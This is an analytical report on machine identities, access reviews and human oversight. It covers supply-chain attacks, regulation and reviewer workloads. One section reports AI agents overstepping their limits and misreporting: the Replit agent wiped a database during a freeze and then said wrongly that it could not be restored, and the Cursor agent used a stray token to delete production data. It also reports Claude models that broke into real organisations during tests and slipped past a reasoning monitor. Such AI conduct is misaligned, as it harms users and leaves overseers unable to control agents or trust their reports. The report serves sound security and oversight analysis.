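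An earlier incident, s1ngularity, had already given some token owners a warning. *Shai-Hulud* (ramimac, 2025) reports that the attacker used npm tokens leaked in that incident, so at least some of them had not been cancelled. Filippo's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces s1ngularity to a flaw in an automated workflow that also had unnecessary read and write permissions. A review of the workflow could have removed those permissions, though it might not have fixed the flaw.

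Periodic review was far too slow once the worm was spreading, since thirty-four hours is only about 1.5% of a quarter. Outsiders noticed the attack first. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) records that somebody notified GitHub on 14 September and that the security company Socket disclosed the attack publicly the next day.

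GitGuardian's *Shai-Hulud 2* found that 3,760 (about 11%) of the 33,185 secrets that the worm's second wave exposed in November still worked when GitGuardian checked them, and that more had probably worked at the time of the leak. The share was much higher for npm tokens, which are the ones that allow a worm to spread. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* cites the security company Wiz, which found that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid.

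After the worm, GitHub planned to make stolen tokens less useful by limiting npm publishing tokens to seven days and moving developers to trusted publishing, in which the build system proves its identity for each release and stores no long-lived token. npm had offered trusted publishing since July 2025, two months before the worm, but GitHub had let developers adopt it at their own pace.

### An attack through AntV in May 2026

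Eight months later, attackers used the same approach on AntV, a widely used set of packages for drawing charts. Microsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that they took over the account of someone who maintained the packages and published malicious versions of them. The malicious versions reached other packages that depend on AntV, including one with more than a million downloads a week. The malicious code ran silently during installation and stole credentials from GitHub Actions, including those for GitHub and Amazon's cloud.

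The hijacked account belonged to a maintainer, and maintainers need permission to publish. A reviewer would have rightly approved this access, and the attack would still have gone ahead. The code sought credentials belonging to many organisations. Good records of those credentials would have helped a company replace them quickly afterwards, but would not have prevented the code from being installed.

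Approving each release is more promising. In the same month, npm introduced staged publishing, which GitHub (2026) describes as optional. A new version waits until someone approves it with a second login check. A maintainer can refuse a release simply because she didn't make it, while a clerk has to judge whether a refund is deserved. Most packages also have far fewer releases than a billing agent has refunds, so maintainers are less likely to approve by reflex.

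The approval offers little protection if the attacker controls both the account and its second login check. In June GitHub began freezing important npm accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to object. It also announced that the next major version of npm would not run packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them. The malicious code in AntV's packages ran during installation, so that change might have protected the victims more than anything their own reviewers could do.

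### Which incidents become public

Few victims publish anything. CyberScoop reports that the attackers targeted more than 700 Drift customers, but nearly 40 (about 6%) had said publicly that the incident affected them. More than 20 of those were cyber security companies. Some of the 700 may, like Okta, have lost nothing and so had little to announce. Even so, security companies are heavily over-represented, and they probably have better logs and more staff than most victims. An ordinary manufacturer might never find out which of its service accounts an attacker had used.

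Severe incidents are also more likely to become public. A forgotten test application that exposes one department's holiday calendar will not lead to a public report, so these five incidents can't show how much harm a typical neglected credential does. They can't show how often reviews work either, because public cases are those in which a review failed or did not take place. If a reviewer had removed Microsoft's test application in 2022, there would have been no incident to report.

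Early reports can also be wrong in good faith. Cloudflare thought in October 2023 that it had contained the Okta incident, and Microsoft had no evidence in January 2024 that anyone had reached its source code. Both later corrected themselves. Filippo complains that people write much more about what attackers did than about how they first got in. Oversight gets even less coverage, because forensic investigations rarely cover ownership and inventories. The table's answers on those two subjects are therefore its least certain.

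### Volume, ownership or design

| | Cloudflare, 2023 | Microsoft, 2023–24 | Drift, 2025 | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | AntV, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known owner? | Unclear | Unclear before the attack | Yes at Zscaler | Varied by victim | Yes for the hijacked account |
| In an inventory? | Probably, but staff thought it unused | Unclear | Yes at Zscaler | Varied by victim | Varied by victim |
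| Standing access? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to half of the leaked secrets | Yes for the hijacked account |
| Wider than needed? | Probably | Yes | Probably | In some cases | Unclear |
| Length of exposure | 36 days after the Okta breach | At least six weeks | About 12 days from first theft to cancellation | About 34 hours of visible leaks | Unclear |
| Who noticed? | Cloudflare, through an automated alert | Microsoft's security team | Salesloft, after the theft | Outsiders | Microsoft |
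| Would a good review have stopped it? | Possibly | Probably | Possibly at Zscaler, unlikely elsewhere | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The number of credentials did the most harm at Cloudflare, where staff had to change thousands in a few weeks and were very likely to make a few mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of missing none falls from about 5% with 3,000 credentials to 0.25% with 6,000. Microsoft had far more applications than people could examine one at a time, but a reviewer who started with the most powerful ones would probably have reached the test application early.

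The Cloudflare incident was also a failure of ownership, since anyone responsible for the Smartsheet account would have known it was in use. Microsoft's test application and the npm tokens that still worked after s1ngularity were probably neglected in the same way. In each case, somebody needed to know what the credential was for and have a reason to act.

System design contributed to all five incidents. Cloudflare's credentials still worked four weeks after they leaked. Microsoft allowed a test account to exist without a second login check, and a test application to have privileges over corporate email. Drift's tokens worked from any IP address unless the customer had restricted them, and one supplier stored them for hundreds of companies. On npm, one developer's credential was enough to send new code to thousands of machines, which ran the code when they installed it.

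Access reviews could have fixed some of these problems, such as the test application's privileges, but reviewers mostly decide who should have access, not how a credential works after it is stolen. A company whose only machine identity was a well-documented Drift token in daily use could have lost its support records as easily as a company with 100,000 machine identities.

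## Incidents in which AI agents misused the access they had

In the five incidents just described, outsiders used credentials that belonged to somebody else's software. An AI agent can do similar damage with access that its owner gave it, because it chooses its own actions.

Suppose a nightly billing job has permission to delete customer records but never does so. The permission is harmless unless someone steals the job's credential or an engineer adds a faulty line of code. Even without an attacker, an AI agent that handles disputes and has the same permission might delete a customer's record tomorrow because two similar records look like the cause of a double charge.

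An agent can also do harm because an outsider has planted instructions in something it reads, which is called prompt injection, or because an attacker has taken control of it. Better login checks may prevent a takeover, but they don't stop prompt injection or the agent's own misjudgement, because the login is genuine in both of those cases.

### 290 reports about coding agents

The best collection of cases concerns coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where developers report bugs, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which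 the user had asked for the destructive action. They developed their categories by hand from 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

Of the 290 reports, 158 were classed as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The causes come from all three groups, and one report could have several.

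| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Limits of the program that runs the agent's commands** | 218 |
| **The model** | 168 |
| Wrong action | 130 |
| Instructions not followed | 56 |
| Prompt injection | 21 |
| **The user's review** | 105 |
| Automatic approval | 80 |
| Uninformative prompt | 31 |

The 105 reports are weaker evidence about careless reviewers than they seem, because in 80 of them actions went ahead under automatic approval, with no reviewer who could have missed a warning. In "YOLO mode", for example, the agent runs everything without asking. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but a bug report seldom shows why someone changed a setting, and experiments on approval are better evidence about motives and attention.

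The 31 uninformative prompts are more troubling, because even a careful user could have approved them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script to run. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a long shell script, and the user chose the option that let Codex edit files with the script's editing command from then on without asking.

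Many of the failures would still happen with better prompts. In 77 reports, the agent could use an ordinary shell command to get around a restriction on its built-in tools, for example to read a file that the user had blocked. Strict settings also caused problems. One user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

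Coding agents usually run with the user's privileges, and 42% of the 207 incidents and exploits involved harm to things outside the project, such as system files, personal documents or secrets. In cases where the reports showed how the agent reacted, 68% of the time it carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% of the time it gave a false account. Users who rely on the agent's summary will therefore often learn of the damage late. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

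Prompt injection accounts for 21 reports, or 7%, compared with 130 in which the model simply took a wrong action. The true share of prompt injection could be higher, because users tend to notice and report missing files but may not know when an attacker has copied a key.

Like breach records, these reports can't show how often harm occurs. Claude Code has the most reports (97), but it may also have had the most users. Zhong and colleagues also built a file system to fix these problems, so they had a reason to look for causes that a file system can address.

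### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with the coding agent on Replit, a software development platform. After nine days he told the agent to change nothing in the code. He returned to find that it had erased the app's database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The app, the database and the agent were all inside Replit, so the agent didn't need to borrow a login or find a password. It apparently used the access the platform had given it to work on the project.

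Lemkin had approved work on the app and then withdrawn that approval. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. But he gave both instructions only in conversation, and neither removed the agent's permission to alter the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, which hold the data an app uses. Fortune (2025) adds that Replit introduced a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would have prevented most of the harm, because an agent confined to a development database can delete only test data. An approval prompt that the agent couldn't skip would probably have worked too. Lemkin could have refused the command without understanding it, because no changes are allowed during a freeze.

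The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but the rollback worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY (2025) reproduces. He might have given up recoverable data if he had relied on the agent's advice.

### A token for domain names

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential problem, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and that volume held the production database.

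The agent had found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. The Daily WTF quotes Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, who wrote that his company had created the token only to add and remove custom domain names. He did not know that it could also delete volumes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's design and an industry that markets safety faster than it delivers it.

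Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project. He concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Narrower tokens might still not have been enough, because as he describes them, they mainly limit where a token works, while PocketOS needed a limit on what the token could do. If the domain names and the database belonged to the same production project, even a token for that project alone could probably have deleted the volume.

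PocketOS had approved a task in staging and a token for domain names, and according to Abdelwahab, nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Monitoring the agent would have done little to prevent the deletion, which took nine seconds according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. An approval prompt before the command could have helped a little. The word "volumeDelete" in the command was a clear warning, but the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. A developer who believed that the agent was working in staging could easily have mistaken it for a test volume.

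Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions through this route, like those on its website, take effect only after 48 hours. The delay protects customers even if the token is too powerful and nobody is watching.

Journalists widely quoted the confessions that Replit's and Cursor's agents generated when their users questioned them afterwards. Replit's included the claim that it had "panicked", and Cursor's that it had guessed instead of verifying. The agents' commands and the token's permissions are better evidence of what happened.

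### Claude models outside their test environment

Four Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and no person intervened.

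Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to register an account at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had started with no accounts on the outside systems. Neither the account it created nor the strangers' accounts it used would have appeared in a list of identities that Anthropic had issued.

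Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of this episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear limits in the instructions might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but they would be a poor safeguard on their own. In similar reruns, Mythos 5 continued despite stronger signs that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

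People had approved attacks only on fictional targets, and had deliberately left out the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. McKerchar, writing for Sophos, also treats them as failures of containment. That is convincing for these incidents, but isolation isn't always possible, because many ordinary agents need internet access for their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had intentionally given it internet access.

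Some of the incidents went undetected for months. Anthropic found the first three break-ins in July by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts, and the earliest had happened in April. The search, which used an AI agent, missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. People can make the same mistake, as Anthropic did in July when it accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that conclusion in September and now considers the models' behaviour misaligned, because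 they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and took harmful actions to complete a task.

### The Binance theft

Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. One of Binance's own AI tools played a part, but outsiders were using it. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the company's account:

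- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- In September, a second engineer had an interview for a job that did not exist. His supposed employer gave him a coding assignment that infected his work computer.
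- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to get into the computers of the first engineer and a third one. On the first they found a token for deploying containers.
- On 29 October, they used the token from the third engineer's computer to deploy a container and run a script. Within minutes, Binance's wallets began sending them money.

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered in the theft. Binance's timeline doesn't show that the attackers needed AI of their own. Four days before Binance published its findings, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported the view that the theft was the start of a wave of AI hacking. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI makes hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), which may be true in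 general.

The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when his computer was infected by a fake copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install all kinds of software. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* "vibe coding", blames staff who program with AI, but the attackers could have baited the advertisement with something else.

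Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the attackers' use of the victim's AI was new. He points out that fake recruiters, malicious files and excessive permissions are old methods, and none of them requires a model. His account fits the timeline best. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the tool's role by saying that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets. The tool led them only to two engineers' computers, and they reached the wallets nine days later with a stolen token. It is unclear what the tool was allowed to do, or whether the attackers could have reached those computers without it.

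No one at Binance had approved any of these steps, and the attackers worked through the engineers' own computers and credentials. Narrower access could have stopped them, either by keeping the AI tool from reaching colleagues' computers or by requiring more than one engineer's token to deploy software near the wallets. An approval prompt from the AI tool would probably have been useless, because it would have appeared on a computer the attackers controlled.

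### Agents and ordinary machine accounts

| | Replit | PocketOS | Claude tests | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Agent's action | Agent's action | Agent's action | Theft |
| Identity used | The agent's access on Replit | PocketOS's account at Railway | The model's own new account and other organisations' credentials | Engineers' logins and a deployment token |
| What people had approved | Work on the app, then no changes | A task in staging | Attacks on fictional targets | Nothing |
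| Would narrower access have prevented it? | Yes | Yes, if the token had allowed only domain changes | Yes, by isolating the tests | Probably |
| Would closer watching have prevented it? | Probably, with a prompt the agent couldn't skip | Possibly | Probably, with automatic blocking | Possibly, in the nine days before the theft |

None of these four cases began with hostile instructions, so the evidence on such instructions comes mainly from the 21 reports of prompt injection. Narrower access would also help against prompt injection, because an agent that can't read a key can't send it to an attacker, even if a web page contains instructions to do so.

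Abdelwahab compares the PocketOS agent with an automated deployment job. Railway's system treated the agent's request as it would have treated the job's, because both would have presented a valid token. But an engineer writes a deployment job to use a particular token for a particular purpose, and the job has no reason to search other files for a better one. The agent did search, and it used a token meant for domain names to delete a database. Abdelwahab also argues that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. People don't always stop, but his point about agents is consistent with the 68% of cases in which coding agents carried on as if nothing had happened.

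In an access review of the billing job, a reviewer can compare the service account's permissions with what the code does. For an agent, the reviewer also has to include every credential the agent can find on the machine where it runs, and the review is out of date as soon as an engineer saves another token there.

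## How many reviewers the rules would require

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how often reviews happen, which accounts they cover and how thorough they are, since tracing every credential an agent can reach takes far longer than ticking a box beside its name. Security standards and laws specify some of these factors, but they leave companies more freedom than the term "access review" suggests.

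### The payment-card standard

Companies that store, process or transmit payment card data must follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Version 4.0.1 was still current in mid-2026, when the industry body behind the standard asked for comments on the text, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has stricter review rules for people's accounts than for software's. A company must review all user accounts and their privileges, including suppliers' accounts, at least once every six months. For application and system accounts, such as the billing job's service account, the company sets the interval itself and justifies it in a written risk analysis. The analysis must identify the assets and threats and explain how the interval keeps the risk low.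 The company must re-examine the analysis at least every twelve months, according to the copy of the text in Securitm's *Requirement 12.3*. A company could therefore review low-risk service accounts once a year if it can defend that choice to an assessor.

Both reviews must cover all the accounts in question. The company must correct any unsuitable access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. But the standard sets no minimum time per account and doesn't explicitly require a person to look at each one. A script could compare every service account with an approved list of privileges and show a manager only the differences. The manager could then sign a single statement covering all the accounts. A strict assessor might object, since the stated aim is for management to verify that the privileges are correct.

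The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which are non-binding guidance, exclude AI from management-level approvals because it cannot take responsibility. They call for one named person to answer for what each AI system does, though that person doesn't have to approve every step. When AI installs software patches, for example, the Council accepts anything from one blanket approval to a separate approval for each machine, depending on the company's risk analysis.

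### What auditors look for

Many technology companies also undergo SOC 2 audits, in which an outside auditor examines their security controls and wants evidence that access reviews took place. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes such requirements from experience with agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Access reviews in this deployment found service accounts with permissions that no job role justified, because the company had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task. Findings like these count against a company in an audit even if nobody has attacked it.

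US credit law, by contrast, requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the main reasons accurately, so the lender must be able to reconstruct what its agents did in each case. It needs a good record of every decision, but it doesn't need a person to approve each one in advance. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day. Guda and colleagues add that the US bank regulators' guidance on managing models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

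The European Union (2024) requires financial firms to update access rights at least once a year, and every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. The word "update" is useful because a review can end without any change to the account. NHIMG, an industry website about machine identities, describes a "reviewed but not removed" problem, in which a reviewer marks access as unnecessary but it stays in place because nobody is responsible for removing it.

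### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, a standard that sets no number of overseers or checks.

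The Act requires a human check of each case only for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people each spent one minute on every match, checking 1,000 matches a day would take about 33 hours of work a day. Lawmakers evidently saw that this could become a burden, because EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an overseer who can decide "if, when and how to intervene".

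These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

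Many company agents will fall outside Article 14. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) class agents as high-risk if they screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but not if they do ordinary customer service, even if they issue refunds. The billing company's dispute agent would therefore probably be exempt unless its output fed into decisions about credit or insurance.

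| Rule | How often | Must a person check each case? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, user accounts | At least every six months | Not explicitly, but management must sign |
| PCI DSS, application and system accounts | The company decides and justifies it | Not explicitly, but management must sign |
| EU rule for financial firms | At least yearly, or every six months for critical functions | Not explicitly |
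| AI Act, most high-risk systems | While the system is in use | No |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Before anyone acts on a match | Yes, two people, with some exceptions |

The number of people Article 14 will require in practice depends on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A company with one overseer for 500 recruitment agents could pass a checklist by showing that she has training and a stop button. An experiment might show that she misses most of the errors, and the company would then have to hire more overseers or give her fewer agents.

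### Reviewers for 10,000 employees

Suppose a company decides that a person will look at every machine identity after all. The time this takes in a year is

hours = identities × reviews per year × minutes per review ÷ 60.

A company with 10,000 human identities, all of them employees, would have 170,000 machine identities at 17 to 1, the lowest ratio counted in running systems. Reviewing each machine identity twice a year, at five minutes per review, would take about 28,300 hours, or about 18 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year each. The company would need about 114 reviewers at the survey's ratio of 109 to 1, and 150 at 144 to 1, the highest ratio from running systems. Reviewing the 10,000 employees' own accounts in the same way would take one person.

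The time per review matters even more than the ratio:

| Time per review | 17 to 1 | 109 to 1 | 144 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.6 reviewers | 4 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 4 | 23 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 18 | 114 | 150 |
| 30 minutes | 106 | 681 | 900 |

All the inputs except the ratios are assumptions. Two reviews a year is the PCI DSS minimum for user accounts, applied here to machines. The Center for Internet Security's quarterly reviews would double every number in the table, and annual reviews would halve every number. Five minutes is enough to check an account's owner, its purpose and when anything last used it, if somebody has recorded all three. Otherwise, half an hour may be too little, because the reviewer has to find an engineer who remembers the account.

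The calculation also leaves out the work of removing access. If one review in ten leads to a change that takes half an hour to make and test, the average review takes eight minutes, and the company with a ratio of 109 to 1 needs 182 reviewers.

Assessors examine written procedures and the documented results of reviews, and interview the people responsible. None of this requires a company to record how long the reviewer spent on each account. At a ratio of 109 to 1, four people who spend ten seconds per account can produce the same signed list as 114 people who spend five minutes. A company under pressure to pass an audit therefore has a reason to use only four reviewers.

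The numbers are probably too high in other respects. PCI DSS covers only systems within its scope, and a company may keep its card payments on a small part of its network. Many identities are also copies issued from one definition, like those of the nightly billing job, and a reviewer needs to check only the definition. If each definition produces 20 identities on average, the 109 identities per employee come from about 5.5 definitions, and the company needs 6 reviewers instead of 114.

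### Twenty-two hours of approving a day

Approval prompts increase with agents' activity, so they need a separate calculation. The 2026 survey put the number of agents at 79 for each human. If each agent asks for 100 approvals a day and each approval takes ten seconds, the work for one person is

79 × 100 × 10 = 79,000 seconds, or about 22 hours a day.

Nobody can do this. Even someone who did nothing else for eight hours could answer only 2,880 prompts, or 36 per agent.

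The count of 79 is not reliable, however, and the 100 approvals are an assumption. Microsoft's half a million internal agents produced about 65,000 responses a day, or 0.13 per agent. If every response needed one ten-second approval, 79 such agents would take up less than two minutes of a person's day, and about 23 people could handle the approvals for all of Microsoft. A single response can involve many actions, so the workload would be higher, but idle agents don't create an approval problem.

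A single busy agent can take up much of a clerk's day if its requests need thought. A clerk can notice in ten seconds that a payment has an extra zero, but to decide whether a customer deserves a refund, she has to read the customer's message and look up the payments, which might take two minutes. At that speed, 100 requests take more than three hours, so a clerk who does nothing else can supervise only two agents. The company would then have done little more than change the clerk's job to checking agents' requests.

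### Do high ratios make human oversight impossible?

The calculations suggest an argument that many discussions of machine identities leave implicit:

1. Companies have around a hundred machine identities for every person, and the number is growing.
2. Human oversight means that a person checks every identity or every action.
3. Every identity needs about the same amount of attention.
4. No company can supply enough people for that much checking.
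5. Human oversight of machine identities is therefore impossible.

There is good evidence that the number of identities is growing, but not that the ratio is a hundred to one. At 17 to one, the workload would be less than a fifth of what it would be at 109 to one.

Even at 109 to 1, a company with 10,000 employees can supply 114 reviewers, which is 1.1% of its workforce. The percentage is the same for a company of any size. If all employees shared the work equally, each would spend about 18 hours a year on it, but some, such as salespeople, wouldn't know what a deployment token is for. If only 500 engineers know enough, each would spend about 360 hours a year on reviews, close to a quarter of their working time. This is possible, but most companies would refuse to pay for it.

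Growth in the number of identities may lead to a shortage of people to review them. If identities increase by 44% a year, as they did in Entro's data, while the workforce stays the same, the share of staff needed for reviews would rise from 1.1% to 7% in five years. Entro's rate may be too high, but the share will keep rising as long as identities grow faster than the workforce. There are already too few people to handle approvals if agents are busy and each request takes minutes.

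The claim that oversight means checking every case is weaker. Of the rules described here, only the one on biometric identification clearly requires a person to check every case. Companies have long used samples, exceptions and spending limits to control work that nobody could check completely. An accountant who audits 200 invoices out of 200,000 is still overseeing the company's payments, though she will miss some errors. People who conclude that oversight is impossible have usually shown only that checking every case is too expensive.

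### Seventeen accounts that deserve a day each

Reviewers could save time by concentrating on the identities with the most permissions. In Veza's data, 0.01% of machine identities held 80% of cloud permissions, which would be 17 out of 170,000. A reviewer who spent a full eight-hour day on each of the 17 twice a year would use 272 hours, about a sixth of her working time. At a ratio of 109 to 1, there would be 109 such identities, and reviewing them the same way would take slightly more than one person's working time.

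But permission counts don't measure risk well, since a refund agent can do harm with only two permissions. Ranking credentials by permission count would probably not have put the stolen Drift tokens near the top. Ranking them by what people think they are for would be no better, because it would have put PocketOS's domain-name token near the bottom.

A better ranking would be based on the worst thing each identity could do, such as moving money, deleting data or reading customers' records, and on whether strangers can influence what it does, as they can with an agent that reads messages from them. Suppose the company picks a further 1% of its identities on these grounds and reviews each for half an hour twice a year. At 17 to 1, this adds 1,700 hours, and the company needs 1.2 reviewers in total instead of 18. At 109 to 1, it needs 8 instead of 114.

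The remaining 99% would get no regular human attention. Attackers who understand the ranking could look for accounts just below the cut-off, and attackers got into Cloudflare using four credentials that staff had dismissed as unused. Checking a random sample of the rest would help show whether the ranking works. If a reviewer checks 300 of them and finds no dangerous account, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are dangerous. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours, whether the company has 170,000 identities or a million. But 1% of a million is still 10,000 accounts, so a sample that can reveal a widespread problem could still miss a single forgotten credential that an attacker could use.

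All of this requires a nearly complete inventory, which most companies don't have. The equal five-minute reviews would require one too.

### Checking as the scarce input

Economists have begun to treat the supply of human checking as a limit on what companies can gain from AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first falls as computing power and available knowledge grow. The cost of verification is

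wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ experience.

Each part of this applies to the dispute agent. An experienced clerk recognises a suspicious refund faster than a beginner, which lowers the cost of each check, but she also earns more. If she takes two minutes instead of five but earns three times as much, each check costs 20% more. The time it takes to learn whether a decision was right matters because somebody remains responsible for an undetected error. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses will complain the next day, but one who receives an undeserved refund will say nothing, and the mistake may surface only in the annual accounts.

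Access reviews do badly on this measure. An unnecessary permission can sit unused for ten years without causing harm, so a reviewer who wrongly approves it may never find out. The formula probably overstates the effect of this delay, though. Taken literally, it makes a check 180 times as burdensome if it takes 180 days instead of one to learn whether the decision was right, even if the reviewer spends the same two minutes on it.

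In the model, a company uses an agent for a task if that costs less than a person's wage, and verifies the result if doing so costs less than a fixed budget. Tasks that pass both tests make up the "verifiable share". Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen because computing power can keep growing while working hours cannot.

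The gap understates the problem unless the two sets of tasks overlap as much as possible. Suppose agents can cheaply do 70 of 100 tasks and people can afford to verify 50, a gap of 20. If all 50 verifiable tasks are among the 70, agents do 20 tasks that nobody checks. But if the 50 include all 30 tasks that agents can't do cheaply, people can verify only 20 of the agents' tasks, and the other 50 go unchecked even though the gap is still 20. A company would need to know which tasks it can verify, and a single ratio can't show that, just as a machine-to-human ratio can't show which accounts are dangerous.

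The model's harshest assumption, that unverified work produces nothing of value and only adds risk, is implausible for much ordinary automation. A billing job that no one has reviewed for years can still send correct invoices every night, and most refunds from a reasonably good agent are probably right. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate what share of the work can be verified in any real company. Its account of why checking becomes scarce is more convincing than its prediction of how much damage will follow.

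People learn to check work by doing it, so one prediction is that if agents take over the routine tasks of junior staff, fewer people will later have the experience to supervise agents. The evidence is a study, cited by Catalini and colleagues, that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. That decline could have other causes, and it is still unknown whether it will lead to a shortage of experts. The capacity model above treats all reviewers' hours as equal, but an engineer who has built deployment systems will notice more in five minutes than someone hired to work through a list.

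Using AI to check AI agents would avoid the shortage of human reviewers, but an agent and its checker may share blind spots, as Anthropic found with the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident.

### Who pays when nobody checks

Skipping reviews can be a sensible business decision even if it is bad for everyone else. If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year, an hour of her time costs $62.50, and reviewing one account for five minutes twice a year costs about $10.40.

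The possible saving is much less certain. Two rough calculations from Sophos's survey put the yearly chance of a breach through any one machine identity at 1 in 130,000 and 1 in 2.6 million. Neither is reliable enough to guide a real company, but they can show how the incentives work. With the survey's average recovery cost of $1.78 million for these breaches, the expected loss is about $14 per identity a year at the higher rate and 70 cents at the lower one.

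If reviews prevent half of these breaches, then at the higher rate the company spends $10.40 to save $7, so it skips the reviews. But customers whose data leaks, and other companies that attackers reach through the same credentials, also lose money. If their combined losses equal the company's, the reviews prevent $14 of damage in total and are worth their cost, but the company still has no financial reason to pay for them. Economists call these outside losses an externality, and Catalini and colleagues expect it to grow as companies deploy more agents than they can verify.

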